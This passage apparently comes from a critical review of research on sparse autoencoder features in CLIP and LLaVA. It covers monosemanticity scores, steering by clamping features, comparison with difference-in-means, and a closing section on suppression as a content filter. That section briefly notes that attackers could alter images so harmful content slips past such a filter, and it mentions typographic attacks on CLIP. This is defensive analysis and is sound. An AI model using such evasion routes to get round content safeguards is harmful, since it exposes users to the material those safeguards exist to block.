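|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (kingdoms) | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 (phyla) | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3 (classes) | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 4 (orders) | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 5 (families) | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Later groups contain more specialised features, and the average MS rises at every step. The match with the taxonomy is much weaker. Features for whole kingdoms should have a depth near 1, but the first group's average is 3.33, so a typical pair of its top images shares a class, such as birds. That group has only three features, so its average could easily be due to chance. The average depth falls in the second group before rising again, and it varies by little more than one level of the tree across all the groups. Even the modest conclusion Pach and colleagues draw, that the SAE's hierarchy "can be aligned" with the human one, overstates the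 match.

Judging a feature by its top 16 images may be part of the problem. A feature for animals in general might look like a bird feature because its 16 strongest responses are all to birds. MS also includes the weaker responses, so it would give this feature a low score. This fits the first group's related top images and average MS of 0.06. But a feature that responded to birds and, more weakly, to unrelated things would produce the same results. Selecting features by MS will therefore tend to discard broad features as well as those that respond to unrelated things.

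### Overlap between features

High-scoring features would be less useful if many of them were copies, so Pach and colleagues checked for duplicates in the Matryoshka SAE with expansion 16, again on CLIP's final layer. They compared the top 16 training images of 12,278 features, or about 75 million pairs. About 16,000 pairs shared at least one image, and only 20 shared more than half of their combined images, which requires at least 11 shared images out of 16.

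The test rules out copies, but it can't show that each feature has its own concept. If every feature's 16 images were drawn at random from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about 15,000 pairs of features would share at least one image, almost the number Pach and colleagues found. Two features for the same breed of dog could also pass the test. If each feature's 16 top images were drawn at random from the breed's 1,300 photographs, the two would have no images in common about four times in five. There are twelve features for every ImageNet class, so some duplication of this kind seems likely.

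### MS on other models

Other groups have since applied MS to new models, usually with changes that make their scores incomparable with the original scores. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs inside Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal LLM, on image patches and text tokens together. At layer 15, the features that respond to both kinds of input had an average MS of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues infer that single concepts are harder to learn from images than from text.

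They computed MS from each feature's ten stored top examples per modality instead of a whole image set, and used SigLIP 2 to embed only the active patches or words. Using only top examples removes most of the weak responses that lower a feature's MS in the original method. The gap between images and text may also come from the reference encoder. If SigLIP 2 places any two short pieces of text closer together than any two image regions, text will score higher regardless of what the features represent. A baseline for each modality, like the one Benson and colleagues calculated, would show whether this happens.

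Scoring the modalities separately also doesn't test whether a feature has the same meaning in both. Liao and colleagues asked a language model to summarise what each feature responds to in images and in text. At layer 15, the two summaries were consistent for only 32% of the features that respond to both. One feature from their own improved SAE responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, so it could score well in each modality despite having two unrelated meanings.

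*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares MS with a score based on written explanations of features. The researchers trained SAEs on patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, and had a language model explain each feature from captions of the patches that activate it. A language model then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other images, and the correlation between predicted and real activations is the feature's score. The researchers checked this score in their own user study. The paper reports that the established metrics, including MS, don't correlate with this score or with one another.

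This is compatible with Pach and colleagues' user study, in which people judged whether a feature's top images look alike. Predicting activations is a harder test because the explanation also has to be right about when the feature stays off, so a feature can have sixteen similar top images and still fail.

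## Steering LLaVA through its vision encoder

The monosemanticity score (MS) depends only on which images activate a feature, so a high score can't show whether LLaVA uses that feature when it answers a question. Pach and colleagues tested for such use by setting single features by hand and comparing LLaVA's answers before and after.

### The clamping procedure

Pach and colleagues place the steering SAE, which has 65,536 features, after layer 22 of CLIP, where LLaVA-1.5-7b takes its 576 patch tokens. They clamp one chosen feature by setting its activation to the same value α in every patch token. They leave the other activations unchanged, and the decoder turns each edited set of activations back into a token.

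If the feature has direction w and its activation in patch i is a_i, clamping changes the reconstructed token v̂_i to

v̂_i + (α − a_i)w

For most features, a_i is zero in most patches, so clamping adds the same vector, αw, to nearly every patch. A real pencil would take up a few patches, but a clamped pencil feature is equally active in all 576.

To suppress a concept, Pach and colleagues set α to negative values, which the SAE's encoder never produces. This pushes every patch away from the concept, including patches that never contained it, whereas setting α to zero would only delete the feature.

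Steering can also target a single object, which clamping a feature in every patch can't do. In one example, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) steered only the colour of a yellow taxi towards pink and then asked the model what was unusual about the picture. In most of the paper's examples, the model could still perceive the other properties of the steered area.

### Inserting pencils and removing knives

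The main example of insertion uses feature 39, which Pach and colleagues labelled "pencil" after looking at its top images. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem followed the instruction and mentioned the colour white. As they raised α, the poem took on attributes of pencils, and at the highest values it was only about pencils. They got similar results when they asked for the title of a scientific article and raised features for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows.

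To test suppression, Pach et al. used a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, and one of a laptop beside a pencil holder. LLaVA at first described everything in both. As they lowered the knife feature, LLaVA began to call the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while still describing the board and the strawberries. In the second photograph, it called the laptop a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it, while still describing the pencil holder.

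The wooden utensils suggest that the knife feature doesn't contain all of CLIP's information about the knives. There are about 65 features for every ImageNet class, so several probably encode part of the same concept. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, suppressing a concept through one feature required very large negative values, but lowering three dog features by 10 each removed a dog more reliably. Small values were enough to insert a concept.

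### The comparison with difference-in-means

Training an SAE to get a steering direction uses more compute than necessary if a simpler method works as well. Difference-in-means (DiffMean) needs only example inputs with and without a concept. It subtracts the mean activation for inputs without the concept from the mean for inputs with it, and uses the difference as the steering direction.

Pach and colleagues compared the two methods on the concepts of 100 SAE features. To test insertion, they strengthened the concept and gave LLaVA ten unrelated requests, such as "Invent a new holiday". To test suppression, they weakened the concept and asked LLaVA to describe images, some of which contained it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

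| | SAE feature | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion** | | |
| Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Request followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Suppression** | | |
| Concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The suppression result is more convincing because the two methods removed the concept equally often, but the SAE preserved unrelated content more than twice as often as DiffMean. One plausible reason is that a DiffMean direction includes whatever tends to accompany the concept. Photographs of knives also contain boards, food and hands, and subtracting their average would remove some of those too. An SAE has separate features for the surroundings, so its knife direction is less likely to include them.

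The insertion result is harder to interpret. With DiffMean, the model inserted the concept slightly more often but failed to follow the request much more often, and a higher steering strength alone could cause both differences. The love poem shows the same trade-off between inserting the concept and following the request within a single feature. Comparing the methods over a range of strengths would show whether the SAE's directions are better or were only applied more weakly.

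The lead in insertion is also small, at 6.6 points. Each rate comes from about 1,000 answers, but ten answers produced with the same feature aren't independent. If the features differ a lot in how well they steer, the effective sample could be closer to 100, and the lead could then be due to chance, though the 19-point gap in suppression probably couldn't be.

The choice of concepts favours the SAE, because the test includes only concepts that the SAE already had a feature for. DiffMean can produce a direction for any concept with enough examples, including those the SAE has no feature for.

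Steering with the SAE is unreliable in absolute terms. It met both criteria in fewer than half of the insertions and just over half of the suppressions, although Pach and colleagues write in their introduction that they can insert or suppress "any discovered concept".

*SAE++* (2026) tests a random steering direction, a control that the comparison with DiffMean lacks. Across ten concepts, the random direction inserted the concept in 5.2% of cases, about the same as no steering (4.7%). But it suppressed the concept in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0% without steering. So a few apparent suppressions may only reflect damage to the image representation. The MSAE baseline, probably a Matryoshka SAE, reached 41.0% for insertion and 22.6% for suppression, and the new method, a cascade of SAEs, reached 72.6% and 35.7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Pach and colleagues, but they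 suggest that suppression rates vary a lot with the set-up.

### The one-word test

Pach and colleagues also ran a simpler check on more features. They asked LLaVA to say in one word what an image showed, while clamping one feature at a time to 100. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between LLaVA's word and the clamped feature's top 16 images.

The similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259 on a white image, averaged over the first 1,000 features. It rose from 0.211 to 0.263 with ten features and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, so the effect doesn't depend on the image being blank.

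For scale, ImageNet images average 0.283 with their correct class name and 0.185 with a random one. Pach and colleagues describe the improvement on the white image as a gain of 22% within this range, but 22% is the gain relative to the unsteered value:

(0.259 − 0.212) / 0.212 = 22%

Relative to the range, the gain is more than twice as large:

(0.259 − 0.212) / (0.283 − 0.185) = 48%

The effect is therefore stronger than the paper reports. However, the first 1,000 features aren't a representative sample. If the SAE uses the default nested groups, these features all belong to the first group, which has 4,096 features and is probably the broadest, and they may affect the tokens more than most features do. In that case, the test leaves out the later groups, which make up 94% of the SAE.

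The one-word format also hides side effects. If clamping made LLaVA answer every question with "pencil", the feature would still do very well on this test.

### Whether monosemantic features steer better

Pach and colleagues recommend MS as "a strong tool" for choosing features to steer with. Their main text doesn't test whether features with higher scores steer better, and the limitations they added to the final version give reason to doubt it. A feature for golden retrievers can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and some features have no clear effect.

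Pach et al. suggest that LLaVA's language model may not understand such fine distinctions, or may not be perfectly aligned with the vision encoder. The first explanation would be easy to check by showing LLaVA real photographs of golden retrievers. If it names the breed, the language model can make the distinction, and the problem lies in the steering.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined the link across a whole SAE. They trained an SAE with the same width, layer and dataset as the steering SAE, and measured interpretability with CLIP-Dissect instead of MS. CLIP-Dissect compares a feature's activations across many images with CLIP's similarity between those images and each of 1,197 concept names. The best-matching name becomes the feature's label, and the strength of the match is the feature's interpretability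 score.

To measure steerability, they clamped each feature on a white image, asked for one word and compared the answer with the feature's label. They first counted a feature as interpretable or steerable if it scored above the average. They then repeated the count with a lower bar for steerability, the average score of CLIP's original neurons:

| Share of features | Above-average steerability | Steerability above original neurons |
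|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.8% | 29.1% |
| Interpretable only | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| Neither | 36.3% | 17.9% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that only about 19% of features are both interpretable and steerable. This figure depends heavily on the threshold they choose, and about 17% of features would be both even if the two properties were unrelated. Comparing interpretable features with the rest is more informative. With the first threshold, 49% of interpretable features are steerable, compared with 41% of the others. With the second, the figures are 75% and 71%. Interpretability is therefore a weak predictor of whether a feature will steer LLaVA.

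Even this weak link between interpretability and steerability may be partly an artefact of the list of names. If the list has no good match for a feature, the feature gets a low interpretability score and a poor label. LLaVA's answer then won't match the label, so the feature's steerability score is low too.

The same experiments include a more direct, though still imperfect, test of MS. When Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 most steerable features and added some new units, the average MS hardly changed, from 0.517 to 0.520. If monosemantic features steered much better than others, selecting for steerability should have raised the average noticeably. The new units contribute to the second average, so they could hide a small effect. (The reference encoder here is a CLIP model, not DINOv2.)

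Another reason to expect a weak link is that MS doesn't involve LLaVA, and how well a feature steers depends on the model that receives the altered tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues compared 1,329 concepts in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, an image generator that works from CLIP's representations, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between a concept's steerability in the two models. The models use different versions and layers of CLIP, which may account for some of the mismatch, but no score computed from the image encoder alone could predict both results well.

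Joseph, Suresh and colleagues steered CLIP itself rather than a chatbot. They also found that most units are hard to steer, with only 10% to 15% of CLIP's neurons and SAE features steerable by their measure. The SAEs still provided thousands more steerable units than the original model because they are much wider.

### Adding concepts that the SAE lacks

The SAE may have no feature for the concept a user wants to steer. Kulkarni and colleagues compared their SAE's labels with two lists of concepts related to ImageNet and found that 27% of one list and 45% of the other were missing, even though the SAE had been trained on ImageNet.

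Their remedy is the concept bottleneck SAE. They delete the features with the lowest combined scores for interpretability and steerability, keep 30,000, and add about 2,200 units for concepts on the user's list that the remaining features don't cover. They train these units to restore the lost reconstruction quality, to match CLIP's estimate of how strongly each concept is present in an image, and to produce the same concepts when the reconstruction is fed back through the concept encoder.

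Average steerability on a white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250, but most of this gain comes from deleting features. The retained features average 0.252 and the new units 0.219. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the retained features partly by their steerability, so a higher average was almost guaranteed. The new units are useful because they cover missing concepts, and they steer somewhat better than the original SAE's average feature.

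### Evidence from language models

Steering with SAEs beat DiffMean in Pach and colleagues' experiments, which is somewhat surprising given earlier results on language models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on AxBench, their benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering with them. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, including DiffMean and asking for the concept in the prompt.

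Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the choice of features matters more than the method. A feature can respond reliably to a concept in the input without making the model produce it, so they select features by their effect on the output. They also add a multiple of the largest activation at the current token to the feature's existing value instead of clamping it, so the size of the change adapts to the input. A fixed α of 100 may be too strong for some features and too weak for others, which could make some look less steerable than they are.

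Results also vary by task. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), a single well-chosen SAE feature usually improved mathematical reasoning more than a mean-difference direction did. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, solved 18.9% of a set of school-level problems with the feature and 13.0% with the mean difference, which worked mainly by making the model start its answer with "If". But prompting the larger Gemma-2-9B with eight worked examples gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the best SAE feature.

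One reason to expect SAEs to do better in LLaVA is that steering changes the image tokens before the language model processes them. The model therefore treats the change as information about the picture, which it has learned to describe. A feature that detects pencils should then be a natural way to make LLaVA respond as if the picture contained pencils. But Kulkarni and colleagues found a weak link between interpretability and steerability, which suggests that this advantage is limited. Selecting features by their effect on LLaVA's answers is probably better than selecting them by MS.

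The comparison with DiffMean also leaves out prompting, which did so well as a baseline in language models. A user could ask LLaVA for a love poem about pencils, or tell it not to mention knives. To be useful in practice, clamping would have to beat these instructions or work where they fail. For example, it might help an operator who wants to hide a concept from the model whatever the user asks.

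### Use as a content filter

Pach and colleagues call suppression a promising strategy for filtering out "harmful or undesired content" before it reaches the language model. Their examples are knives on a cutting board and a laptop, and they report no tests with harmful images or with users trying to get around the filter.

The success rates are too low for a filter. Suppression left the concept in place in more than a third of cases and degraded unrelated content in almost a fifth. Partial suppression may be worse than none, because a model that describes a knife as a wooden utensil misdescribes a dangerous object. Complete suppression is also a problem, because a language model that gets no information about the harmful part of an image can't refuse the request or warn anyone about that content.

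The filter may also miss harmful content because the SAE learned its features from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects and animals. The SAE may have no usable feature for some types of abuse or for threatening text in an image. An attacker could also alter an image so that the harmful content reaches LLaVA through features the filter doesn't change.

The closest evidence on hostile inputs comes from Joseph and colleagues, who suppressed SAE features in CLIP to defend it against typographic attacks, in which misleading words in an image cause CLIP to misclassify it. They reported state-of-the-art results, which is encouraging, but defending a classifier against a known attack is a much narrower task than filtering everything a chatbot might see.

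For many purposes, it would be simpler to use the features as detectors. If a feature responds reliably to a type of harmful image, an operator can read its activation and block the image without steering LLaVA. MS is also more relevant to this use, since it measures what activates a feature. The detector would still have to outperform an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples.
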